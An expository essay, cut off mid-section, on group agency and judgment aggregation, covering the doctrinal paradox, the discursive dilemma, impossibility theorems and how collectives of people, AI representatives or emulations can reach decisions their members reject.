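# What protects the members when many human-derived agents form one group agent

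## What a group agent is, and which collectives are in question

A group agent is an organised collective that forms its own judgments and goals and acts on them fairly consistently. Companies, courts, churches, trade unions and states are the usual examples. Its members are the agents whose judgments or actions make it up. So far these have mostly been people, but AI representatives and emulations could in principle take a person's place. An AI representative is an AI agent that takes part in a collective decision on behalf of a particular person. An emulation is a hypothetical software copy of a particular human brain that thinks as that person would. People, AI representatives and emulations are all human-derived agents. When many of them form one group agent, the group can adopt a judgment or goal that its members reject, and the members may then have few ways to resist it.

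A collective can arrive at a result that none of its members chose. In November 1990, California voters faced 28 statewide propositions, on subjects from child care to term limits. In *The paradox of multiple elections*, Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) examined the votes of about 1.8 million people in Los Angeles County. The majority results on the individual propositions formed a package of 11 approvals and 17 rejections that none of those people had voted for.

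Three voters and three propositions are enough to produce the effect. Suppose each voter rejects a different proposition and approves the other two. Every proposition passes by two votes to one, so the group approves all three, although no voter approved all three.

The Los Angeles result is less surprising than it sounds, because 28 yes-or-no questions allow about 268 million combinations, and nearly all of them were bound to attract no voters, as Brams and colleagues acknowledge. The result also doesn't show that people disliked the outcome, since someone who lost on one proposition out of 28 might be quite content. Their smaller cases are harder to dismiss. On three environmental bond issues, the county approved two and rejected one, a combination that fewer than 6 per cent of voters had backed, while 26 per cent wanted all three and 25 per cent wanted none. In 1993 the US House of Representatives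 passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, though only 18 per cent of its members voted for both. The budget passed with no Republican votes, and the trade agreement passed with the support of most Republicans and a minority of Democrats.

None of these packages contradicts itself. Buying two bonds and refusing a third may be confused, but a government can do it. When the propositions are logically connected, however, the majority's views can conflict. In Pettit's (2003) *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, workers' majority views on the reasons for a pay sacrifice commit them to making it, though every one of them rejects it. But it is not obvious that "Los Angeles County voters" decided anything as a group, as opposed to 1.8 million people each deciding something. That depends on what it takes for a collective to be an agent.

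### The test of agency

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit identify agents functionally, by what a system does rather than what it is made of. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* sets out three conditions. First, an agent has some picture of the world around it, which serves as its beliefs. Second, it has goals, which are states of affairs it is set to bring about. Third, it can act on its surroundings to reach those goals, guided by its beliefs. Someone who wants tea, believes there is tea in the kitchen and goes there meets all three.

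The conditions must require some flexibility, or they would count too many things as agents. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but nobody counts it as an agent. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) contrasts it with a simple robot whose only goal is to stand fallen bottles upright on a table. The robot has to detect each bottle's size, shape and position and adjust its movements accordingly. Although it may fail in poor light or knock a bottle to the floor, it is still an agent, if a very limited one, because it pursues its goal across varied circumstances.

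Someone who accepts all this for robots might still think that a company's beliefs are just shorthand for what its managers believe. List replies in two steps. First, social scientists cannot make sense of what firms and states do without treating them as agents. Economists model the firm as a rational actor, for example, and students of the Cold War modelled the two superpowers as players in a game. Second, if the best explanation of a thing's behaviour requires attributing some property to it, that is a provisional reason to think it has that property. Anyone who could explain the firm's conduct just as well by the manoeuvres of the people inside it would undercut the first step.

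List also disagrees with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" as an agent is one. List treats successful prediction as evidence of agency, which itself consists in meeting the three conditions. The two views will rarely lead to different verdicts on an established firm, but they could for software, since a chat interface can sound as if it has a single settled opinion when nothing stable lies behind it.

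Many collectives fail the test. The pedestrians on a street are a mere aggregate, and so are all the people with even telephone numbers. Crediting either set with beliefs explains nothing. People who act jointly are a harder case. Pettit describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to rescue a child in trouble in the water. They share a goal and carry out a plan together. But nothing determines what the group would have done if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff, because the strangers have no way of making plans as a group beyond the one that was obvious in the situation. List similarly says that when workers strike or villagers cooperate to provide a public good, the individuals remain the agents. By contrast, a corporate agent such as a company, a church or a club has standing procedures for working out what to do next, and those procedures survive changes of personnel.

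By that standard, the Los Angeles electorate is a doubtful case, because it had a fixed procedure for answering each question but none for making the answers fit together. The House of Representatives comes closer to meeting the standard, and the state of California, with its legislature, courts and agencies, comes closer still.

### Pettit's five elements

The strangers on the beach lack organisation, which Pettit breaks down into five elements: flexible pursuit of purposes, the acquiescence of members, the authorising of a voice, the construction of that voice, and a capacity for commitment. The robot and beach examples have already illustrated the first. The other four concern how separate agents come to act as one.

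Acquiescence means that members go along with the parts the group assigns to them and to everyone else. Pettit requires that they do this intentionally, at least in the weak sense of knowing that their actions help to sustain the group, but not that they do it voluntarily. A worker who joins a company because the alternative is starvation is still a member, though perhaps an unwilling one. Membership is therefore poor evidence of consent, and gives little support to the argument that members have accepted whatever the group later does to them.

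Pettit contrasts human groups with ants and bees, which also pursue goals together, but through dispositions over which the individual insect has no discretion. Pettit assumes that people could not be recruited in this way without knowing it, because they regard whatever they do for a group as their own action, for which others could in principle blame them. This assumption is about people, and extending it to software requires an argument. An AI representative that votes as its training disposes it to vote may be more like a bee. If anyone acquiesces in such a group, it is the person who switched the representative on, who may know very little about what it does afterwards. An emulation that thought as its original did would presumably acquiesce or refuse as a person does.

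In the simplest arrangement, which Pettit takes from Thomas Hobbes, the members authorise one spokesperson to state what the group believes and wants. The group holds a belief because the spokesperson has ascribed it and the members have agreed to act accordingly, so the spokesperson is not reporting on a group mind that already exists. Few real groups run like this, and Pettit concedes that such a body might be better described as one powerful individual with helpers. Most groups have to form their views from those of many members. Hobbes thought majority voting on every issue would be enough, but Pettit disagrees because it can give a group contradictory views on which no agent could act. Somebody has to check the votes against one another and revise the result, and the group's view on some issue then no longer matches what most members think about it.

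The capacity for commitment follows from the rest, though Pettit doubts that groups could do their usual work without it. A person who announces an intention and then fails to act on it can say "I misread my own mind" or "I changed my mind". A group cannot use the first excuse, because the announcement itself created the intention. When others will reward it for being dependable, it can also give up the second by pledging to stick to a course. This is how companies sign contracts that people rely on. Members may benefit from pledges the group makes to them, but a pledge to outsiders also gives the group a reason to hold its course when the members object.

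### Three kinds of collective

Human organisations are the only group agents with which people have long experience, and nearly all of the theory is about them. List points out that members can disagree deeply about a group's direction, and fight over it for years, without the group ceasing to be an agent, as long as its overall behaviour still makes sense as that of an agent. Some organisations follow a brief set by others, like an appointments committee or a trust bound by a trustee's instructions. Others, like a political movement drafting its programme, have to find their own common grounds.

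Software that acts for an individual user already exists, but a standing body of such AI representatives that forms its own goals and binds the people they represent is still closer to a proposal than to an institution. The representatives would be the members and cast the votes, but the people they represent would have the most at stake because they would live with the results. A safeguard for the representatives, such as a right to be heard before a decision, helps the people they represent only if the representatives convey those people's views faithfully.

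Groups of emulations are hypothetical, since nobody has emulated a human brain. They are worth including because an emulation would combine features that no human has together. It would have a person's judgments and, arguably, a person's interests, but it would also be a file that someone could copy or switch off. Whether such members, or the groups they form, have moral standing is a separate question from whether they pass the test of agency.

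List draws a parallel between firms and AI systems that bears on all three kinds. Both are non-human agents that pursue goals and change the social world, and both combine information from several sources and need to keep the result coherent. List even treats group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, one that runs on social "hardware" where a robot runs on electronic hardware and an animal on biological. List acknowledges that the parallel is limited, because a group agent is made up of people and cannot act without their participation. People design and operate an ordinary AI system, but it may need none of them once it is running. A group of AI representatives falls between the two. Its members are software, so the group could keep running if every person it represents stopped paying attention, and in that respect the people have less power over it than employees have over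 a firm. List wrote about single AI systems and human groups, and did not argue for this extension.

### What members think and what is good for them

A member's judgments are what the member thinks is true or right, and a member's interests are what is good for that member. People confuse the two when they say that a group should "respect its members", but a decision rule can serve one well and the other badly.

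Theories of voting have long divided over whether a vote should express a preference or a judgement. On the preference ideal, as Brennan and Pettit describe it in *Unveiling the Vote*, a vote should show how the voter ranks the options all things considered. Brennan and Pettit expect private interest to dominate that ranking. On the judgement ideal, voters should express their opinion of what is best for everyone, counting their own interests no more than anyone else's. Two voters with different preferences can both be right about what suits them, but two voters who disagree about the public good must each think the other mistaken.

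A single count can give a bad result when it mixes votes based on self-interest with votes based on beliefs about the common good. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) retells an example by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. Option A is in the interest of 40 per cent of voters, and option B is in the interest of the other 60 per cent. In both groups, 80 per cent believe that B serves the common good. Suppose the first group votes for its own interest and the second votes for what it believes is the common good. A gets all of the 40 per cent plus a fifth of the 60 per cent, so it wins with 52 per cent, although it serves a minority and only 20 per cent of voters believe it serves the common good. Wolff's case may be rare in practice, but ballot papers don't show which kind of vote they record, so no one can correct the count for the mixture.

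The difficulty remains even when members' motives are not mixed. Suppose all the members of a savings club sincerely judge an investment safe. Under a rule that follows their judgments, the club will buy it, and they will all lose money if they are wrong. A manager who knew better could prevent the loss by overruling them all. Political theorists call this the choice between delegates and trustees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* defines a delegate as someone who follows constituents' expressed preferences and a trustee as someone who follows their own understanding of the best course. Anyone who builds an AI representative faces the same choice, though the literature on it concerns human politicians. A representative that repeats its user's opinions can carry the user's mistakes into the group. To aim at the user's good instead, it needs an account of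 that good, which the user may not share.

The distinction also limits what the formal results can establish. Most of them come from judgment aggregation, which studies how to combine members' yes-or-no judgments on connected propositions into one set of group judgments. A proof that a procedure respects the members' judgments does not show whether it serves anyone's interests.

### Answerability

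A group agent is answerable to its members when they can learn what it does, demand reasons for it, and change or stop it. The nearest idea in political theory is accountability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as either constituents' power to punish a representative who goes against their wishes or the representative's responsiveness to them. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin recommended judging representatives by the reasons they give when they disobey their constituents' preferences. Her standard suits group agents well. If a coherent group must sometimes depart from what most members think, doing so can't in itself be a failure, but it looks like a failure when the group doesn't explain the departure and members have no power to reverse it.

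The Los Angeles voters had some of this. They could read the results, and they could hope to undo a proposition at a later ballot. But they had nobody to ask for the reasons behind the package, because nobody had chosen it.

Pettit says that members of a group agent remain ultimately in charge, even when the group's views differ from theirs. This is plausible for three people who notice that their votes conflict and talk until they decide which one to drop. But Pettit also allows a group to give a committee the authority to dictate that choice, and the other members then control the group only as far as they control the committee. Whether a group forms views of its own is a separate question from whether it is answerable for them, and whether it is answerable depends on who holds which powers.

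Answerability can also harm the members. Brennan and Pettit argue that voting should be open because people who must defend their votes in public will vote more responsibly. Open votes would also make it easier to trace why a group did what it did, but they expose voters to bribery, intimidation and blackmail. Brennan and Pettit think many contemporary societies can avoid these dangers without a secret ballot. A member who depends on the group for a livelihood, or an emulation that depended on it for the computer it ran on, would have more reason than most to want the vote kept secret.

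## How consistent members can produce an inconsistent group

Members can demand reasons for a decision only if the group has reasons that support it. When a group votes separately on the reasons and on the decision, its majority views can contradict one another even if each member's views are consistent, so the group may have no reasons that support its decision. Legal scholars first described the problem in courts with several judges.

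### The three-judge court

*The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager 2004) describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The judges vote as follows.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Y | No | Yes | No |
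| Judge Z | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

No judge has made a mistake in logic. Judge Y sees no contract and Judge Z sees no breach, so both find for the defendant. Yet the majority views are that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable.

The verdict therefore depends on which votes the court counts, a problem known as the doctrinal paradox. If the court counts only the votes on liability (a conclusion-based procedure), the defendant wins by two to one. If it instead counts the votes on contract and breach and applies the law to the results (a premise-based procedure), the defendant loses.

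The inconsistency arises because different people make up the majorities. X and Z find a contract, and X and Y find a breach, but only X finds both. The same happens in a court of any size whenever a majority accepts each reason but only a minority accepts all of them. It can also happen when either of two reasons would be enough. Pettit takes an example from Kornhauser and Sager in which an appellant should get a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the last accepts neither. A majority therefore wants a retrial, but a majority also rejects each ground for it. In an actual case, *Arizona v. Fulminante*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 1991, most justices accepted the premises that called for a new trial, although most would have refused one by their own reasoning.

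A commenter on *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus*, a forum post that summarises Pettit's argument, saw no paradox, objecting that there is no single majority because a different one forms on each question. The commenter argued that people who want to decide whether the defendant is liable should vote only on that. The point about majorities is correct, and it explains the group's inconsistency. The advice works for a group that needs only a verdict, but it is less help to a court, which has to publish reasons that later courts will rely on, or to a committee that must show it followed its instructions.

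### A decision that every member rejects

In the contract case, at least one judge agrees with whatever the court decides. In Pettit's workplace example, the group can reach a decision that no member agrees with. The employees of a company they jointly own must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They have agreed to decide on the basis of three issues: whether the danger is serious, whether the safety measure would be effective, and whether the members could bear the loss of pay. Each employee will vote to give up the pay rise if they answer yes to all three, and against it otherwise.

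| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Pay sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the chair holds a vote on each issue and derives the decision from the results, the company will make the sacrifice, even though all three owners oppose it and each has a good argument against it.

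This result requires at least three reasons. If there are only two and every member rejects at least one, then at least half the members must reject the same one, so it can't have a majority. With three, each reason can be rejected by as few as a third of the members, so all three can pass.

The result may or may not be bad for the workers. If each majority is right, the danger is serious, the measure works and they can afford it, so they will be better off with the protection that none of them voted for. If any majority is wrong, they will have given up pay for nothing, or given up more than they could spare. They can't tell from the votes alone whether each majority is right.

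Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma, because any group that reasons its way to decisions can face it, whether or not the law tells the group how to reason. The group can let every majority vote stand and accept that its views may be inconsistent, or it can keep its views consistent by overruling a majority on some issue, which need not be the conclusion. For example, the workers could keep their pay and decide, against the votes of B and C, that the safety measure is ineffective. Pettit thinks lawyers tended to overlook this option because legal doctrine treats the verdict as what must follow from the other judgments.

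### Why time makes the problem hard to avoid

Many groups never agree on a list of reasons. Their members vote for the same policy on different grounds, so they have no shared premises to vote on. Such groups might seem safe from inconsistency.

Pettit argues that a group's own past decisions will come to serve as premises. Suppose a political party decides by majority vote in March not to raise taxes. In June it votes to increase defence spending. In September it must decide whether to increase other spending.

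| | March: raise taxes? | June: raise defence spending? | September: raise other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | No, reduce it |
| Member B | No | No, reduce it | Yes |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each member has a budget that adds up. A would pay for defence by cutting elsewhere, B would cut defence to pay for the rest, and C would raise taxes and spend more on both. The party, however, is now promising to spend more on everything without raising taxes. (The example needs the assumption that the party won't borrow. A party that was happy to run a deficit could keep all three promises.)

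No member changed their mind between March and September, and the party's positions were consistent until the last vote. If the party now keeps to its earlier decisions, it must cut other spending, which two of the three members oppose. If it had voted in a different order, a different majority would have been overruled. Voting first on defence and other spending would have committed it to a tax rise, and voting first on taxes and other spending would have committed it to a cut in defence. Whoever sets the order of the votes may therefore have more influence than any voter, and the members may not notice.

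Pettit argues from cases like this that any group with a lasting purpose will face the dilemma. To pursue a purpose together, people have to judge what opportunities they have and how best to use them. Unlike a tug-of-war team, they usually have to discuss these judgments, so the group builds up a record of what it has said. Sooner or later that record will leave only one consistent answer to some new question. The group must then choose between that answer and whatever the members would now vote for.

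The group will also be under pressure to choose consistency. Actions based on contradictory judgments can't all advance the same purpose, and a party with contradictory policies will be ridiculed by its supporters. The group can't always restore consistency by revising what it said before, because then no one would take its commitments seriously. Pettit allows that a group may sometimes withdraw an old commitment, or even live with an inconsistency, openly or otherwise, but it can't make a habit of this and still be an effective agent.

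The argument shows convincingly that past judgments will constrain new ones, but not that members will often want to vote against the constraint, so "inevitable" is too strong. A party whose members mostly think alike could go for years with consistent majority votes. The dilemma would remain a risk but rarely arise. The size of the risk depends on how members' judgments are distributed. The first question, though, is whether majority voting causes the problem, since a group could presumably use some other rule.

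### The List–Pettit theorem

In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that a large class of other rules also fails. They considered a group of two or more members and an agenda containing at least two basic propositions, p and q, together with "p and q" and its negation. In the court, p is "there was a contract", q is "the defendant broke it", and "p and q" amounts to liability. They looked for a judgment aggregation rule that meets the following conditions.

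- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of members' judgments, so long as each member's own judgments are complete and consistent. A rule that works only when members happen to agree on enough things would fail.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members trade places. If Y and Z swapped all their votes, the court would reach the same view on everything. No member's vote has special weight.
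- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition. If exactly the same people accept p as accept q, the group must accept both or neither.
- Complete and consistent output: for each proposition on the agenda, the group accepts either it or its negation, never both, and it accepts whatever follows from the other things it accepts.

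No rule meets all of these, and the proof for three members is short. Universal domain means that the rule must handle the pattern of votes in the contract case, shown below with a separate column for the negation.

| | p | q | p and q | not-(p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Supporters | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

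The propositions p, q, and not-(p and q) each have exactly two supporters. A different pair supports each one, but anonymity means that only the number of supporters can matter. Systematicity means that the same number of supporters must lead to the same result for each proposition. So the group has to accept all three or reject all three.

The rule must either accept all three propositions, p, q and "not-(p and q)", or reject all three. If it accepts them, it must also accept "p and q", which follows from p and q, but it has already accepted the negation of "p and q". If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", because it has rejected "not-(p and q)". But p follows from "p and q", so it must also accept p, which it has rejected. The group therefore contradicts itself in both cases.

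This extends to any larger odd number of members if we add them in pairs, with one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both. Every pair adds one supporter each to p, q and not-(p and q), so the three totals stay equal and the same argument applies. With an even number, List and Pettit use a pattern in which "p and q" and its negation have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither.

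Majority voting falls under the first case in the proof because it accepts all three propositions. A unanimity rule would fall under the other case. None of the four propositions in the table has three supporters, so the group would accept none of them and have no view about liability. Raising or lowering the number of votes required only moves a group from one kind of failure to the other.

The proof doesn't depend on what the members are made of. List and Pettit had committees and parties in mind, but the result also applies to AI representatives and emulations if they give yes-or-no judgments and the rule combining those judgments meets the theorem's conditions. People are less consistent than the theorem assumes, and AI representatives may well be too. But as List and Pettit point out, a rule that fails with perfectly consistent members will still fail when it also has to handle inconsistent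 ones.

Software members could easily report probabilities or estimates instead of yes or no, but the problem would remain in a different form. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) considers an expert panel that estimates several linked quantities, including output per worker, and combines the estimates by taking averages or medians. The combined figures can break a constraint that every expert respected. Suppose one expert expects 10 million workers producing $50,000 each, for a total of $500 billion, and another expects 20 million producing $100,000 each, for a total of $2,000 billion. Their average workforce is 15 million and their average output per worker is $75,000, which multiply to $1,125 billion, but the average of their totals is $1,250 billion. Such an error may be easier to live with than a flat contradiction, as a commenter on the forum post suggested, but a board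 deciding whether to sign a contract must still turn the numbers into a yes or a no.

### Weaker conditions and dictatorship

Systematicity is the condition that critics of the theorem are most likely to reject, and List and Pettit themselves call it demanding. A court may have no reason to decide whether there was a contract in the same way that it decides whether to hold someone liable. It could, for example, require a bare majority on the first question and a larger majority on the second.

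Later theorems allow for this by replacing systematicity with independence. Independence still requires the group's judgment on each proposition to depend only on members' judgments on that proposition, but the rule may differ between propositions. In *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2005) combine independence with universal domain, complete and consistent output, and a unanimity principle, under which the group accepts any proposition that every member accepts. They don't require anonymity. They show that only dictatorships satisfy these conditions when the propositions on the agenda are closely enough connected. A dictator here is a member whose judgments the group adopts on every proposition, whatever the other members think.

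The paper's title refers to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about rankings, which is a special case of this result (for rankings without ties). A group can rank options a, b and c by judging three propositions: that a is better than b, that b is better than c, and that a is better than c. If one member ranks them a, b, c, another b, c, a, and the last c, a, b, then majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. This cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox, is the same sort of inconsistency as the one in the court. Arrow showed that with three or more options, a rule that respects unanimity and compares each pair only by members' votes on that pair must make someone a dictator.

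*Aggregation of binary evaluations* (Dokow and Holzman 2010) gives the exact condition for how connected the agenda must be. The main requirement is that a chain of deductions, with further assumptions added along the way, can lead from any position on any proposition to any position on any other. Rankings meet this requirement. For example, someone who denies that a is better than b, and thinks a is better than c, has to accept that b is better than c, so a "no" on one proposition leads to a "yes" on another. The court's agenda does not meet it, because no chain that starts from a "no" leads to a "yes". A judge can deduce "not liable" from "there was no contract", and can deduce "no breach" from "not liable" and "there was a contract".

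Courts can thus keep independence without dictatorship, but the alternative isn't much more appealing. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) reports that on an agenda of this kind, under mild conditions, the only rules that are both independent and consistent are oligarchies, in which the group accepts a proposition only if every member of some fixed set accepts it. If the set contains every judge, the rule at least treats the judges equally, but a single judge who doubts the contract can then decide that issue, and therefore liability, for the whole court. The paper also finds that allowing rules to break the requirements on a very small share of the possible vote patterns does not make a much better alternative available.

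Dokow and Holzman also show that a group can avoid a dictator on some tightly connected agendas. This is possible when the only constraints among the propositions concern whether the number of true ones is odd or even. The group can then fix a set with an odd number of members and accept a proposition whenever an odd number of them accept it. Under such a rule, one more vote in favour of a proposition can defeat it. Dokow and Holzman call this escape "narrow and unattractive". *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (Filmus, 2025) has since extended the analysis to rules that need not respect unanimity, and its main results are formalised in the proof checker Lean.

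These theorems show that a group can't combine its members' judgments on each proposition separately and expect the results to be consistent. Reasonable groups are still possible, and Dietrich and List think the main value of such theorems is to show which conditions a group must relax. The premise-based procedure, for instance, relaxes independence on the conclusion. The workers' company makes the sacrifice because of what its members think about danger and cost, and disregards their unanimous view of the sacrifice itself.

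### How often majorities conflict

An impossibility theorem shows only that a rule fails for at least one pattern of votes. If such patterns were rare enough, a group could decide everything by majority vote and deal with the occasional contradiction when it arose.

List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated how rare inconsistent majority judgments are in a simple model of the court. Each member accepts both premises, only the first, only the second, or neither. The probabilities of these four positions are the same for every member, and no member's position affects anyone else's. The table gives the probability of inconsistency for some of the cases List worked out.

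| Chance (%) of accepting both / first only / second only / neither | 3 members | 31 members | 101 members | 1,001 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 9% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 26 / 25 / 25 / 24 | 10% | 29% | 34% | 54% |
| 24 / 27 / 25 / 24 | 10% | 24% | 24% | 19% |
| 33 / 33 / 33 / 1 | 22% | 91% | over 99% | nearly 100% |
| 55 / 20 / 20 / 5 | 13% | 28% | 16% | under 1% |

In the top row, each member is equally likely to hold any of the four positions, so three members can combine in 64 ways. The majorities conflict only when one member accepts both premises, one accepts only the first and one accepts only the second. This can happen in six ways, or about 9 per cent of the combinations. In a very large group, each premise has an even chance of winning a majority, so both win a quarter of the time. Only about a quarter of members accept both premises, so the conclusion almost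 never wins a majority, and the majorities conflict about a quarter of the time.

The other rows show how unstable this figure is. A shift of one percentage point in two of the chances sends the probability towards certainty as the group grows, while a slightly different shift sends it towards zero. A large enough group is almost sure to contradict itself if each member is more likely than not to accept each premise, but less likely than not to accept both. If any of those inequalities is reversed, a large group will almost never contradict itself. Small panels are much less sensitive to such shifts. On these assumptions, a panel of three has at most about a 22 per cent chance of contradicting itself, whatever the members' chances of accepting the premises.

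To see which cases are likely in practice, List supposed that each premise is either true or false and that each member is more likely than not to judge it correctly. These are the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem, under which large majorities are almost always right. Suppose both premises are true and each member has a 60 per cent chance of being right about each, independently. Then most members will accept each premise, but only 36 per cent will accept both, and a large group will almost certainly be inconsistent. A large group will almost certainly be consistent if members are right more than about 71 per cent of the time, because more than half of them will then accept both premises, or if either premise is false, because a majority will reject the false one.

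When all the premises are true, adding more means that members must judge each one more accurately for a large group to avoid inconsistency. They need to be right about 79 per cent of the time on each of three premises, and about 93 per cent of the time on each of ten. But a longer list also gives the group more chances to reject a premise, and rejecting one removes the conflict. If members in effect tossed coins, the probability of inconsistency in a large group would fall from one in four with two premises to one in eight with three. Longer lists are therefore most dangerous when the premises are all true and the members are fairly good judges.

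Cycles among ranked options behave differently from inconsistent judgments. List found that if members are even slightly more likely to rank the right option first than any other, the probability of a cycle falls towards zero as the group grows. The shortage of well-documented cycles in real elections therefore doesn't show that inconsistent judgments are also rare.

*Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (2014) gives much lower figures, using a model in which agents hold whole theories and revise them by averaging them with those of their peers. The chance of ending up with an inconsistent theory stays below 2 per cent, and it shrinks as the group or the number of issues grows. This doesn't conflict with List's result, because his figures are for how often a group's votes on premises and conclusion fail to fit together, while these are for how often an agent who keeps adjusting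 to others falls into contradiction. But the two results do show that the frequency of the dilemma depends on the model of how people form and combine their views.

List's results depend heavily on judgments being independent, meaning that one doesn't influence another. But a judge who sympathizes with the plaintiff may be more inclined to find both a contract and a breach. If members who are right about one premise are always right about the other, the paradox never occurs. AI representatives would fit the assumption even less well, because several of them might run on the same model and share its mistakes. A thousand representatives that tend to err together are in effect a much smaller group. Contradictions would probably be less common, but only because there would be less independent judgment to combine, and a group whose members all share a mistake will be consistent but wrong. Representatives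 that reflected a thousand users' separate opinions would be closer to List's model, and they could also vote on far longer agendas than any court.

There is little evidence from real votes. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) notes that this kind of analysis, though popular in the study of voting, has received too little attention in judgment aggregation. List offers what he calls anecdotal evidence from the three environmental measures on the 1990 California ballot, where so few voters supported the winning combination. If the state had made another decision depend on exactly that combination, or had asked voters to approve it as a package, the majorities would presumably have contradicted one another. California did neither, so the case shows how easily the conditions for a contradiction can arise but doesn't show how often groups face one.

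## Decision procedures that restore consistency, and what they cost members

Even if majority votes rarely conflict, a group that acts needs a way to settle the conflicts that occur. Several procedures guarantee consistency, but the impossibility theorem implies that each violates at least one of the theorem's conditions. The table shows the results when the workers in Pettit's example use the main procedures. Each reason for the pay sacrifice (the danger is serious, the measure is effective, the loss is bearable) has the support of two of the three workers, but all three oppose the sacrifice.

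| Procedure | What the company concludes | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Accepts all three reasons and makes the sacrifice | Independence |
| Conclusion-based | Makes no sacrifice and has no view on the reasons | Completeness |
| Sequential, sacrifice last | Accepts all three reasons and makes the sacrifice | Independence |
| Sequential, sacrifice first | Makes no sacrifice and rejects whichever reason comes last | Independence |
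| Unanimity | Makes no sacrifice and has no view on the reasons | Completeness |
| Distance-based | Makes no sacrifice and rejects one reason, but it could be any of the three | Independence |

If a group gives up independence, votes on one proposition can change its view of another, while giving up completeness leaves it with no view on some of the questions before it.

### Voting on the reasons or on the decision

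The premise-based procedure, in which members vote only on the reasons, always gives the group a complete and consistent set of views. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, point out that it also makes the reasons public, so people can contest a decision by questioning them. A worker who dislikes the sacrifice can go back to the evidence about the danger and ask for another vote on it. But the workers lose any direct say over the sacrifice, which can be approved even though they all oppose it.

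Premise voting doesn't always favour action. Pettit notes that in the retrial case, where either of two grounds is enough, the appellant loses under premise voting and wins under conclusion voting. When every reason is necessary, premise voting approves everything that conclusion voting does, and sometimes more. When any one reason is enough, it approves the same or less. Whoever drafts the test that links reasons to decisions therefore affects which side benefits.

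Some groups can't use the premise-based procedure. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) notes that not every agenda divides into premises and conclusions. The political party deciding on taxes, defence and other spending could treat any two of these as premises and derive the third.

Under the conclusion-based procedure, members vote only on the decision, so the majority gets what it wants. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List connect this procedure with the liberal idea that a group needs to agree on what to do, while its members may keep their reasons private. That privacy could matter to a worker who would rather not disclose their low savings to colleagues. But the company then has no record of reasons to examine, so if a cheaper safety device came on the market next year, the workers couldn't check whether cost had been the obstacle.

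### Letting earlier decisions bind later ones

Groups often make decisions one at a time. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002) studies a procedure in which the group follows the majority on each new proposition unless its earlier decisions already settle the answer, in which case it follows those. This may suit a court bound by precedent or a group that deliberately decides the most important questions first.

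List adapts an example from Pettit in which three ministers must settle a budget. They all agree that the government can afford two spending increases at present tax rates, but not three.

| | More for education? | More for health? | More for defence? | Raise taxes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Minister 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Minister 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
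| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a government's three ministers vote on taxes in January, education spending in February, health in March and defence in April. They unanimously reject a tax rise, then approve more spending on education and health. By April they have no money left to increase defence spending, although two of the three want to. If they vote on taxes last, all three spending increases pass and the government must raise taxes, which every minister opposes.

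As with the political party's votes, the outcome depends on the order. In this example, as in the workers' case, the group overrules the majority on whichever proposition comes last, so a chair who wants more for defence will put taxes last, and a chair who doesn't will put defence last. List proves more generally that if the majority views conflict over a proposition, one order of voting leads the group to accept it and another to reject it. No rule that treats members equally and always produces a complete set of decisions can prevent this for every pattern of opinions.

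To exploit the order, a chair has to know roughly how the others will vote, which takes guesswork in a human committee. The operator of a group of AI representatives might be able to ask them all in advance and then search for the order that gives the preferred result. List's proof concerns only the pattern of yes-or-no views, so it would apply to AI representatives as it does to ministers.

The order stops mattering if the members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. With an odd number of members, the one in the middle is on the winning side of every vote. The majority views are that member's views, so they are consistent, and neither the chair nor a dishonest voter can gain anything. The workers can't form such a line because each of the three reasons has a different lone opponent, who would have to stand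 at one of the two ends.

List distinguishes two ways a group might meet this condition. Its members may happen to see the issue along one dimension, say from liberal to conservative, perhaps after discussing it. Or the group may forbid them to express views that don't fit. The second way achieves consistency by silencing some members, and it would be easy to do without anyone noticing if the members were software.

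### Requiring more than a majority

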